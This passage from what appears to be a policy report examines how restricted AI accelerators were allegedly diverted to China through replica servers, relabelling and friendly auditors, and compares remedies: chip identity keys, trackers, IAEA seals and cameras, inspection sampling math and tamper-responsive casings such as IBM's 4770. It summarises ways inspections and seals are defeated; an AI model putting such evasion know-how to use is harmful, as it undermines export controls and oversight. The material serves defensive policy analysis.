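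The storage story was itself suspicious. Based on a transaction in the EarthMade case, described below, a restricted server costs roughly $280,000, so 2,107 of them would be worth about $590 million. If they lost that value evenly over a five-year working life, leaving them in boxes would waste more than $300,000 a day. Few honest buyers would accept this for long when other companies badly want the same machines. Super Micro's compliance team seems to have been suspicious too, since otherwise nobody would have needed the false leases.

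Prosecutors also allege that insiders influenced both the holds and the choice of auditor. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, discussed the indictment with Gerut, describing "an entire fake company and Potemkin warehouse" that the compliance function had apparently missed. By this account, one of the seller's own founders was running the scheme that its compliance staff were supposed to catch.

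### Identity by key

Anyone who has read a printed serial number can print it again, but a chip can show that it holds a secret key without revealing the key.

The maker records each accelerator's public key at the factory. At an inspection, the inspector's computer sends the accelerator a new random number. The accelerator signs the number with its private key, and the computer checks the signature against the recorded public key. Answers saved from an earlier inspection won't work, because the number is different each time. A replica cannot answer at all, and a genuine accelerator from another sale will give an answer that doesn't match. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, which it uses for a security feature covered in a later section.

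Such a check would also have made the choice of auditor less important. Someone at the manufacturer's head office could have chosen the random numbers and checked the answers while the auditor in the warehouse only connected the cable, so a friendly auditor could not have made a replica pass. A genuine server with its accelerators removed would also have failed, because the key is in the accelerator rather than on the chassis.

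However, a correct answer shows only that the right chip replied, not that it is in the room. Equipment in the warehouse could in principle relay the question to a real accelerator in another country. The inspector therefore has to control the machine's connections or use one of the remote location checks that the Chip Security Act would require. The possibility of relaying is also why an honest person on site still matters.

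The result of a key check also holds only for the day of the inspection. The 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case were genuine, so all of them would have passed before going to China. Inspectors would have had to return or repeat the check over the network to detect the diversion.

Someone also has to keep a list of which key went to which customer. No single company automatically has this information, because Nvidia makes the accelerator, Super Micro builds it into a server, and a reseller may handle the sale. A buyer could still claim that the machines were in storage and could not be started, but that would be a reason for a second visit, whereas a warehouse full of correctly labelled boxes had seemed to settle the matter. The remaining way to cheat is to extract the keys from real accelerators, which would require defeating the chips' physical protection rather than heating the glue on a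 label.

### What did leave a trace

The most damaging published evidence is the warehouse footage. A label can show only how things stand when the inspector arrives, and the group had time to prepare for that. The cameras recorded the preparations and the faces of the people making them. The Justice Department published stills from the footage along with the charges.

It is hard to know how much the protection helped. Company-1 had rented the warehouse, and the department did not explain in its announcement how it obtained the recordings. If Company-1 controlled the cameras, it could presumably have switched them off or deleted the files, and the investigators were lucky that it didn't. Nobody outside the scheme watched the footage until the servers were in China, so it could not have stopped the diversion.

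The group's ordinary dealings left other traces. Payments for the servers went through banks in New York. The defendants coordinated over encrypted messaging apps, but prosecutors can describe what they discussed, including quantities, destinations in China and ways to hide the scheme from Super Micro's compliance team.

US authorities have also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers, as the previous section mentioned. The people handling the goods don't know which boxes contain trackers, so they can't prepare for them as they can for a scheduled audit. The authorities track only selected shipments under investigation, according to a Reuters report that Nation Thailand published as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Fortune (2025) notes that US law enforcement has used trackers in this way for decades.

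Two people in the trade described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips that had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and in the servers, according to The American Bazaar. They did not know who had placed the trackers or at what stage, but guessed that the Commerce Department's export control bureau was involved, perhaps with Homeland Security Investigations or the FBI. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) also mentions Super Micro servers. Dell said it knew of no such trackers in its shipments, and Super Micro and AMD declined to comment, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*.

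A tracker on the outer box has the same weakness as a label, because it stays with the box when the servers are removed. The logistics company in the Super Micro case allegedly repacked the servers before sending them to China, which would have left such a tracker behind in Southeast Asia. A tracker inside a server would have stayed with it, at least until someone opened the casing and noticed it. Trackers also become less effective as more people learn about them. Five other people in the server supply chain knew of the practice even before Reuters reported it, and a smuggler who knows will search. Searching takes time, though, and a smuggler who finds no tracker can't be sure there isn't one.

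### The scale of diversion

The Super Micro case is very large compared with what outsiders can find in public records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, published a study in September 2026 based on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts and bought through companies without credentials. C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted accelerators, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

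Together these finds are worth about $15 million, or 3 percent of what the group in the Super Micro case allegedly diverted within a few weeks. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips named in the documents and its Chinese records cover just six months. A server that leaves a warehouse in an unmarked box would not appear in such records as an accelerator.

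The study also examined Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. This finding concerns ownership, so the $4.6 billion does not belong in estimates of smuggled goods.

On September 29, 2026, a federal grand jury indicted Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, using false documents that named acceptable buyers. EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024, according to Kovar (2026), *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6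 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur. A Malaysian official later learned from a co-conspirator that a buyer in China had received them.

In Kovar's account of the EarthMade case, prosecutors describe no replicas or moved stickers. A forged declaration was apparently enough, and the scheme allegedly ran for about two years. The elaborate staging in Thailand may therefore reflect pressure from Super Micro's audits, which at least forced the group to build or buy thousands of fake servers. In another American case that EconoTimes describes, prosecutors allege that a Houston warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN". The Houston labels were meant to disguise real accelerators, while the ones in Thailand were meant to make replicas look like real servers, but both methods work on an official who relies on the label.

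### Tighter checks on buyers

In December 2024, well before the indictment, The Information reported that Nvidia had told Super Micro and Dell to audit their customers in Southeast Asia and verify that they still had the servers they had bought (recounted in Fortune, 2025). The August 2025 count in Thailand was an audit of this general kind.

In mid-2026, Nvidia drew up a list of approved buyers in Asia that left out more than half of its previous customers there, according to the Financial Times, as reported in The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*. It examined buyers more closely in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and allowed the excluded firms to reapply if they made changes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* mentions field inspectors and calls to customers to check that they were genuine businesses. Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes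 reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, linked the tighter checks to the Super Micro investigations. On November 30, Nvidia said it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to its chief executive and its board.

This should make shell companies harder to use. It's less clear that it would have stopped Company-1. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Company-1 was a real business with a prominent place in Thai AI policy, and it would probably have answered a verification call.

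The Commerce Department has since moved some of the checking to before the sale. On November 16, 2026, it announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Previously, a smuggler could name a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore and ship without a licence, as prosecutors in Los Angeles say one group did. The government will still have to check after delivery whether the machines in the warehouse are the ones it licensed.

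## Seals and inspections: what nuclear safeguards have learned

Nuclear policy has long involved checking that controlled goods are still where their owners declared them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body, inspects civil nuclear sites to verify that states are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons, work it calls safeguards. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

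The IAEA's possible adversary is the state it inspects. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, called this a "backwards security problem". That state owns the material and the buildings, can draw on national resources, and has unsupervised access whenever the inspectors are away. A government that wants to track exported accelerators faces much the same problem.

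### How the IAEA seals things

Inspectors fix seals to containers of nuclear material, to critical equipment in plants, and to the IAEA's own instruments. If a seal is intact, inspectors can rely on earlier measurements instead of repeating them. ESARDA (2021), the European association for safeguards research, notes that much nuclear material now sits in thick-walled casks that operators will store for a long time and do not intend to open for stocktaking. Accelerators are harder to keep sealed, because every repair breaks the seal.

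The traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a small copper and brass capsule on a loop of wire. The inspector threads the wire around whatever needs sealing, and the cap snaps shut over the ends. Each seal has a number and unique markings on its inside surfaces, which the IAEA records before use. Staff make the markings by scratching the metal and melting solder into it, then photograph them, Heidi Smartt, a seal specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, told Nuclear Engineering International. On a later visit, an inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire, and takes the seal back to headquarters for comparison with the photograph.

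This resembles the photographed seals that one of Schneier's readers proposed for Cisco's routers. Random scratches are also much harder to reproduce than a printed serial number. The main drawback is delay, because the inspector leaves the site without knowing whether the seal was genuine. A newer model, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, is gradually replacing the old one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Inspectors can check it on the spot with a handheld device.

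Other seals use optical fiber. In the kind that WUSF (2005) described, closing the seal cuts some of the strands in an irregular pattern. Inspectors can check the seal without breaking it by photographing the pattern and comparing it with an earlier picture. An electronic seal sends light around the fiber loop, every quarter of a second in WUSF's example, and records any interruption, so inspectors can also learn when someone opened the seal.

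The IAEA has begun replacing its current electronic seal with one called the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. By mid-2025 it had installed the new seal at eight facilities in four states and finished designing a wireless version. For stores with many casks, it also uses a laser curtain that detects anyone entering the storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask. A data center operator would have a similar choice between sealing every server and monitoring the room.

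### Cameras, surprise visits and refusals

A seal can show that someone opened a container, and a camera may show who it was and what they took. The IAEA puts its cameras in housings that reveal tampering, gives them long-lasting batteries in case the site's power fails, and protects the pictures with three layers of cryptography. In 2023 it monitored 165 facilities remotely. Somebody still has to review the pictures, and the IAEA now uses image recognition software to reduce that work at seven facilities in Canada. The IAEA also owns its cameras, whereas the people incriminated by the warehouse footage in Thailand may have owned the cameras that recorded it.

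The IAEA's standard agreement with states, published in 1972, allows it to make some routine inspections without advance notice, choosing them by random sampling. An owner who doesn't know the date must either keep everything in order at all times or be able to fake compliance convincingly within hours. The group in Thailand knew when the inspector was coming. In its 2025 report, the IAEA called better randomization a key to effective safeguards.

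All of this depends on the state letting inspectors in, as Iran's record shows. In 2005 Iran notified the IAEA that it was resuming uranium conversion and removed the seals. The agency's board held an emergency meeting within days and found Iran in noncompliance that September. In January 2006 Iran removed more seals, at its enrichment plant in Natanz, and the board referred the case to the UN Security Council the next month, as *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts. The seals didn't slow Iran down, but they made it impossible to resume quietly, and the board had a procedure for responding.

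The 2015 nuclear deal let the IAEA use seals, cameras, sensors and daily inspections in Iran. After the United States withdrew from the deal, Iran gradually stopped cooperating, disabling cameras and subjecting inspectors to invasive searches, according to CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026). By June 2026, a year after the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, inspectors still had no access to the damaged facilities. The IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was (Liechtenstein (2026), *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said inspectors would begin by checking whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact (Kelly (2026), *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Any evidence on those seals had been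 of no use for a year because inspectors could not check them.

### The Los Alamos and Argonne tests

The physicist Roger Johnston led a Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1992 and later at Argonne National Laboratory. The team studied whether people could defeat seals, which means removing a seal and putting it back, or replacing it with a counterfeit, without an inspector noticing.

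*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports an early round of tests in which the team defeated all 79 designs. In another early round, defeating a seal took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) gives the fullest totals, covering 244 designs, all of which the team defeated. About half of these were in use for critical applications, and 46 for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world.

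| Across 244 seal designs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies, first time | $78 | $5 |
| Tools and supplies, each later time | $0.62 | $0.05 |
| Time to devise the successful approach | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds of defeat time on average. Electronic seals were not substantially better than cheap mechanical ones. Johnston thought one reason was that inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal had visible signs of tampering.

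Practised specialists achieved these results, and the times leave out their practice, which Johnston said often took much longer than devising the approach. The tests also didn't measure how often a working IAEA inspector would have missed the tampering. The designs are about twenty years old, so the totals don't cover the new seals that the IAEA is now installing. However, the team used only basic tools and skills, far less than a government would have, and said it had not yet seen a seal that required anything sophisticated.

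In a smaller test at a conference on security seals, the team asked 72 tamper-detection experts to identify which food and drug packages someone had tampered with. An undergraduate had prepared the packages quickly with ordinary materials. The experts did no better than random guessing.

### Training, procedure and the reply from users

By Johnston's count, about 60 percent of the team's attacks on seals had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, mostly changes to how people install and check seals rather than to the seals themselves. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* adds that another 27 percent had feasible countermeasures that were not simple or cheap. The remaining 13 percent presumably had no practical countermeasure.

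The most common failing Johnston described was that inspectors don't know what to look for. Most don't have a genuine seal to compare with the one they are checking, and many companies are careless about what happens to used seals. Good inspectors need long training, detailed knowledge of the particular seal's weaknesses, and the habit of looking for the most likely kinds of tampering. He thought a modest seal used with great care could be better than a sophisticated one used badly.

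Some problems are specific to international inspections. Johnston and colleagues noted in 2005 that inspectors are sometimes allowed only to watch while the facility's own staff attach or remove the seals, although few seal designs account for a dishonest installer. They also criticised the IAEA for doing few or no background checks on its employees. The alleged "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case was a weakness of this kind.

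The team's own proposal was the "anti-evidence" seal, which holds a secret showing that nobody has opened it and erases that secret upon intrusion. An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide it. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder would have to know the erased secret to restore it, and the chance of guessing a four-byte secret is about 1 in 4.3 billion. The inspector also has to report the secret to headquarters, so nobody can skip the check and claim to have done it. The parts for one prototype cost less than $8. Devices that erase their keys when someone opens the casing use the same principle.

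Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) reported in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* that seal users and manufacturers "almost never" made the simple changes that would have helped. Some security managers who saw the demonstrations asked whether there was any point in using seals. Few were willing to pay for the training, even for high-security uses. Manufacturers also had a reason not to disclose countermeasures, since doing so would reveal their products' weaknesses.

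Nuclear agencies took the work more seriously than this suggests. The team's sponsors included the IAEA and the US Departments of Energy and Defense, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Vulnerability Assessment Team*. The team also developed seal training for the Defense Department. By 2010 the IAEA required a seal to pass a vulnerability assessment before deployment, as *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010) explains. A seal that fails the assessment late in development could waste years of work, so designers have a good reason to look for weaknesses early. But passing means only that the assessors found no serious problem. Johnston thought an assessment that finds nothing wrong is worthless, because every system has flaws.

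### How many devices to check

Suppose that a data center has thousands of sealed accelerators and inspectors have time to check only some of them. Let *f* be the share of devices that someone has tampered with, *s* the probability that an inspector who checks a tampered device notices the tampering, and *n* the number of devices they check.

A device chosen at random has a probability *f* of being an altered one, and the inspector then notices with probability *s*. Each check therefore produces a find with probability *f·s* and no find with probability 1 − *f·s*. If the checks are independent, the probability that all *n* of them produce nothing is (1 − *f·s*)^*n*. The chance of at least one find is what remains:

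P = 1 − (1 − *f·s*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the devices are altered and inspectors check 300, a perfect inspection (*s* = 1) has a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, of detecting at least one altered device. If inspectors notice half of the altered devices they check, the probability falls to 1 − 0.995^300, or 78 percent. If they notice one in five, it falls to 1 − 0.998^300, or 45 percent.

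Inspectors can compensate for a weak seal by checking more devices. Suppose they check *n* devices at random, a fraction *f* of all devices has been altered, and they notice an alteration with probability *s*. When *f·s* is small, their chance of finding at least one altered device depends almost entirely on the product *n·f·s*, which must be about 3 for a 95 percent chance. If 1 percent of devices have been altered, that means about 300 checks with a perfect seal, 600 if inspectors notice half of the altered devices they check, and 1,500 if they notice one in five.

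The number of accelerators tampered with makes an even bigger difference. The next table shows the chance that 300 checks in a data center with 10,000 accelerators will find at least one that was tampered with.

| Altered devices | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 26% | 14% | 6% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 45% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

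The column for a poor seal shows the odds when inspectors detect tampering only a fifth of the time they check it. Someone who alters a single accelerator has a 0.6 percent chance of being caught, which would deter hardly anyone, but someone who alters a thousand is almost certain to be caught at least once. Petrie and Aarne (2025) rely on this reasoning in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* when they suggest adapting nuclear seals and cameras to AI data centers.

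The deterrent comes from the inspections, not from the work of defeating the seals. At the team's average of 1.4 minutes per seal, one person could defeat a thousand in about 23 hours.

If only one of 10,000 accelerators has been altered, inspectors who check all of them will still detect the tampering only with probability *s*, which is at most 20 percent with the poor seal. Sampling works well against a developer hiding a large training run, who would need to alter a great many accelerators. A spy planting an implant, or an owner extracting a shared key, may need to alter only one, so protection against these threats has to be in the device itself.

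### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that inspectors choose devices at random. If the owner can steer them towards particular racks, or learns the selection early enough to swap devices, the sample may contain no altered devices even if the building contains many. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample from their own list on the day of the inspection, and go to the devices they have drawn. Checking 300 neighbouring machines in one room isn't equivalent to checking a random sample, because the owner could keep altered devices out of that room.

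It also assumes that each check is an independent chance to notice tampering. In practice, one adversary will probably use one technique on every seal, and the same few inspectors with the same training will either recognise it or not. Suppose they are equally likely to recognise it every time or never. On average they still notice half of the altered devices, but their chance of finding at least one in 300 checks is half of 95 percent, or about 48 percent, instead of 78 percent. More checks cannot raise that chance above 50 percent.

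The usual remedy is to use two different kinds of protection. The IAEA calls this dual containment and surveillance, and defines it as two measures with no common way of failing. It recently approved such an arrangement for a dry storage site in Brazil. A second seal with the same weakness as the first would add almost nothing, but if a camera independently caught half of the tampering that a seal missed, *s* would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 and the chance of detection in the example from 78 to about 90 percent.

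The formula does not account for false alarms. If ordinary handling damages 1 percent of seals in a way that looks suspicious, inspectors who check 300 will probably find about three even when nobody has tampered. An owner who has tampered can then blame wear and tear. Someone has to be able to open the suspicious machines to check, which takes time and may expose the owner's secrets.

Finally, inspectors can select only from the devices they know about. The IAEA has the same problem with undeclared nuclear sites, and looks for them with satellite images and with environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear material. Accelerators leave no such traces, but a building with thousands of them is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity.

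## Casings that react: IBM's cryptographic coprocessors

Random inspections are weak against an adversary who needs to break into only one device. Banks have had this problem since the early days of cash machines, because a few secret keys protect all their customers' PINs, and the person trying to steal them may be an employee or the engineer who services the equipment. In the 1970s Mikhail Atalla had the idea of handling PINs only inside a sealed box, as Anderson recounts in *Tamper Resistance*. Engineers now call such a box a hardware security module.

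IBM sells its modules as plug-in server cards called cryptographic coprocessors. The server sends the card a PIN to check or a message to sign, and the card does so without releasing its keys in readable form. The best-documented model is the 4758, which led the market in the early 2000s and was the first commercial product to reach Level 4, the highest level of the US standard FIPS 140. Its successor, the 4764, reached the same level in 2005, according to Cryptsoft's *Certificate 524*. The 4765, 4767, 4769 and 4770 followed.

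### From lid switches to a sensing layer

An attacker could bypass the lid switches in the earliest modules by cutting through the side. Manufacturers then added light and tilt sensors, and later set the sensitive parts in a solid block of hard epoxy. Cutting into the block should at least leave evidence, but Anderson thought the epoxy inadequate against a competent attacker who had even a short time alone with the module. High-end products needed a casing that could detect an intrusion while it was happening.

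IBM surrounded the electronics with a conductor and monitored it. In µABYSS, an IBM system from the mid-1980s, a thin wire was wound loosely around the device, and the circuit erased the keys if the wire broke. IBM's 4758 coprocessor had a flexible urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag conducting paths. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material to make the paths hard for an intruder to find. An aluminium shield under the sheet blocked radio emissions that could reveal what the card was computing.

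The sensing layer needs other sensors alongside it, because memory chips are hard to erase. Very cold memory can keep its contents for seconds or minutes after losing power, and radiation can fix the contents in place. Memory that has held the same key for years can retain a trace of it. In one security module, about 90 percent of the relevant bits returned to the old key's values at power-up. Better modules therefore have temperature and radiation alarms. They also need a battery, since an attacker would otherwise start by cutting the power.

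### What the 4770 does when someone interferes

IBM's 4770 card responds to tamper events in two ways, depending on how serious they are, according to the public security policy that accompanies its certification (IBM, 2023). In a "soft tamper" event, the card keeps its secrets but stops working until conditions return to normal. In a "hard tamper" event, it destroys its secrets.

| Condition | The card pauses | The card destroys its secrets |
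|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Below 0 °C or above 83 °C | Below −38 °C or above 90 °C, or changing too fast |
| Voltage on the 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| Battery voltage | | Below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |
| Penetration of the sensing layer | | Always |

The card destroys its secrets in less than a millisecond because it only has to erase a small, battery-powered memory designed for fast erasure. This memory holds the keys that decrypt the card's encrypted long-term private keys. Once it is erased, nobody can decrypt the private keys. The start-up code also needs the secrets in this memory, so the card never starts again.

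The policy provides no maintenance role, and IBM offers no way to restore a card after a hard tamper event. An owner who wants to wipe the card's permanent keys, for example before throwing it away, has to trigger a hard tamper event, which makes the card unusable. A flat battery has the same effect, so IBM tells owners to check for low-battery warnings as often as possible.

Tamper response also gives the buyer a form of tamper evidence. Each card uses its own private key to prove that it is a genuine IBM card, and a hard tamper event makes that key unreadable. If a newly delivered card gives a valid proof, the buyer knows that its sensors have not registered an intrusion since the key was installed. The buyer doesn't need to photograph a seal or know what a genuine one looks like. If the card is dead, the buyer knows much less, because either an attack or a very cold flight could have caused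 it. IBM recommends looking up which type of event the card reported and comparing it with other logs.

### What Level 4 tests

The 4770 has sensors on every side, as Level 4 requires, and also had to pass a hardness test at −42 °C and 93 °C. The card destroys its secrets just before it reaches either temperature, so the casing should stay hard at any temperature at which the card still holds them.

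The certification covers only particular hardware and firmware versions, and IBM says that a card running any other firmware falls outside it. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) for the 4770 lists "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. Under the older FIPS 140-2 standard, this heading covers attacks such as inferring a key from the power a device draws. IBM may well have protected the card against these attacks, but the certificate is not evidence that it did.

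Few products reach this level. Atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* lists more than 200 certificates from late 2021 to June 2026, and only two are at Level 4, both for IBM cards. Most of the others are at Level 1 or 2. The security processors in AMD's "Genoa" and "Turin" server chips, for example, are at Level 1, which requires no protection against an intruder. The list covers only one of several laboratories, however.

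Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and a small Brooklyn firm called Private Machines. They did not name the devices, but the count matches four certificates: two for IBM's 4769 (sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* and NIST's *Certificate #4553*), one for IBM's 4770, and one for Private Machines' ENFORCER R1. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) describes the ENFORCER R1 as an enclosure that erases its keys as soon as someone tampers with it. Private Machines also advertises a complete Level 4 server, according to HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, so the protection can extend beyond a small card.

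There now appear to be no valid Level 4 certificates, or possibly one. All four certificates were for FIPS 140-2, whose validations moved to the historical list in September 2026. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows two versions of the 4770 still under review for the newer FIPS 140-3 as of November 30, but does not give the level IBM is seeking. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025) shows Private Machines' next model, the ENFORCER R2, awaiting review in September 2025. The R2 is not among the 172 modules that NIST displayed in November 2026, so it may have passed, dropped out, or been one of nine modules that NIST counted but did not display.

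The lapse does not weaken the cards, because the hardware has not changed since the summer. But a buyer who insists on a current Level 4 certificate now has almost nothing to choose from, and the market was already tiny.

### How the 4758 leaked keys with its casing intact

Between 2000 and 2005, Anderson and his students in Cambridge worked hard on attacking the 4758 but never found a way to attack its hardware. The card's operating system was also formally verified, meaning that its developers had proved mathematically that it met its specification.

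The weakness was in IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture, the banking application that most owners ran on the card. Mike Bond and Anderson found that a programmer with access to the bank's computer could send the card a series of commands that made it leak PINs or keys. This logical attack didn't touch the casing, so the sensors had nothing to detect. Petrie and Aarne probably mean this attack when they mention a break of an older IBM coprocessor.

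Level 4 certification did not prevent this, partly because it did not cover the application. The September 2000 certificate for one version of the 4758 applied to "Miniboot Layers 0 and 1", the card's start-up code, according to a copy of NIST's records at Cryptsoft. IBM has since extended the coverage, and the 4770's certificate includes one of its applications. However, critics of FIPS 140 complained that the standard did not deal with attacks through a module's commands at all, so a certified application could still have such a flaw.

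The flaws were also hard to remove because most came from older devices with which the 4758 had to remain compatible. Most other manufacturers' modules were worse. Visa occasionally required new operations to support new payment features, and these introduced new weaknesses into every bank's modules. Anderson reports that many banks now buy expensive modules to comply with the rules and then rely on other controls to protect the modules from attack. Some specialist firms sell firewalls for them.

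Other companies' modules have failed in similar ways. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a software flaw in a Gemalto module that let them install their own firmware and download all its secrets. Anderson says the attacks his group had seen on high-end systems exploited logical flaws rather than physical ones.

A good casing thus leads attackers to target the device's interface instead, which is little help for accelerators. A bank module responds to a fixed set of commands, and its makers still failed to foresee what some sequences of them would do. An accelerator has to run whatever programs its users write, as fast as possible. Its keys would have to sit in a separate block with a much narrower interface, and an attacker would look for mistakes there before trying the casing.

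The lack of a public physical break is fairly good evidence that university researchers with ordinary budgets cannot easily break into the casing, but weak evidence about governments, which would have no reason to publish a success. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably compromise the best current casings, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

### Keys made from the casing itself

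A card like the 4770 has to store a key, detect tampering and erase the key before an attacker can read it. Another approach is to compute the key from the casing whenever the device needs it, instead of storing it.

No two manufactured objects are exactly alike. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, measures these small differences and turns them into a secret key. The usual kind measures memory cells inside a chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest applying the same principle to a conductive mesh embedded in the wall of a casing. The device would compute its key from the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling through the wall would change those properties, so the device could no longer compute the same key.

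The measurements also change slightly with temperature and age, so the calculation has to correct for small differences. A tolerance wide enough for years of ageing will also let some small intrusions go undetected, but a device with almost no tolerance may lose its key in hot weather.

| | Active sensing, as in IBM's cards | PUF in the casing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the key is between uses | In memory | Nowhere |
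| Power when unplugged | Needs a battery | Needs none |
| Speed | Milliseconds or less | Possibly seconds to compute the key |
| After a break-in | The device erases the key | The device cannot compute the key again |

A major advantage of the PUF is that it needs no battery. An accelerator with a PUF could sit in a warehouse for years and still have its key when someone turned it on, whereas the 4770 destroys its secrets if nobody replaces its battery in time.

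The main weakness of a casing that relies on a physically unclonable function (PUF) is that it does nothing at the moment of the break-in. If the accelerator is already running, its circuits hold a working copy of the key, and an intruder might be able to read it before the device next measures the casing. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest combining a PUF with active sensing, or designing the casing so that nobody can reach those circuits without first destroying the mesh.

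PUFs are also better at protecting secrets than at stopping someone from using the hardware. For tampering to disable an accelerator, the key it destroys would have to unlock something the accelerator cannot work without, such as its firmware. But the manufacturer presumably supplies the same firmware for every accelerator of that model. An attacker who obtained one decrypted copy, perhaps from a dishonest employee, could use it on all of them. Pay-TV companies had the same problem with cards that shared a secret.

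### A mesh monitor for less than €10

IBM's sensing layers require special manufacturing processes, which makes them expensive and hard for others to reproduce. Götte and Scheuermann (2026) tried to do the same job with ordinary parts in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, a paper in the journal *IACR Transactions on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems*. They used standard printed circuit boards as the mesh and built a monitoring circuit from components costing less than €10.

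The circuit sends a very short electrical pulse along a track in the mesh and records the echoes. Wherever the track changes, for example because someone has cut it or touched it with a probe, part of the pulse bounces back, and the delay shows how far away the change is. Every mesh produces a different pattern of echoes, so the monitor can store the pattern as a fingerprint and compare later recordings with it.

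The prototype has a time resolution better than 200 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), 25 times finer than earlier work. Signals in a circuit board travel at roughly half the speed of light, or about 3 centimeters in 200 picoseconds. Because the pulse travels there and back, the monitor can distinguish echoes from points about 1.5 centimeters apart. At the earlier resolution of about 5 nanoseconds, the points would have to be nearly 40 centimeters apart, which is larger than many of the devices that need protection.

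Götte and Scheuermann then tested whether a simple program could recognise attacks from the recordings. It detected several advanced types, including probing with an oscilloscope and soldering tiny wires to the mesh, and missed none.

This is a promising result for such a cheap circuit, but it has limits. Perfect detection in a test does not show that the miss rate is zero. If a detector catches all of *n* attempts, one can be 95 percent confident only that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*, so catching 100 out of 100 would still be compatible with a miss rate of 3 percent. The result also applies only to the types of attack tested, and a real attacker would study the monitor and look for a type it handles badly. That would be easier than with IBM's products, because anyone can buy the monitor's parts.

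The count of missed attacks also has to be read alongside a count of false alarms, since a detector that always sounds the alarm misses nothing. To protect an accelerator, the mesh would have to keep the same fingerprint for years next to a chip that repeatedly heats and cools, a much harder test than one on a laboratory bench. The €10 covers only the monitoring circuit, not the mesh, the battery or the mechanism that erases the keys. The journal has awarded the accompanying code and data its "Functional" badge, which concerns whether the material works, a lower bar than independent reproduction of the results.

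### Heat

The most obvious difference between a bank module and an accelerator is heat. IBM's card takes its power from a standard server slot, which supplies at most 75 watts. The server boards in the ENFORCER R1's certificate seem to be Super Micro models for processors of about 100 watts or less. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, and a server usually contains eight of them.

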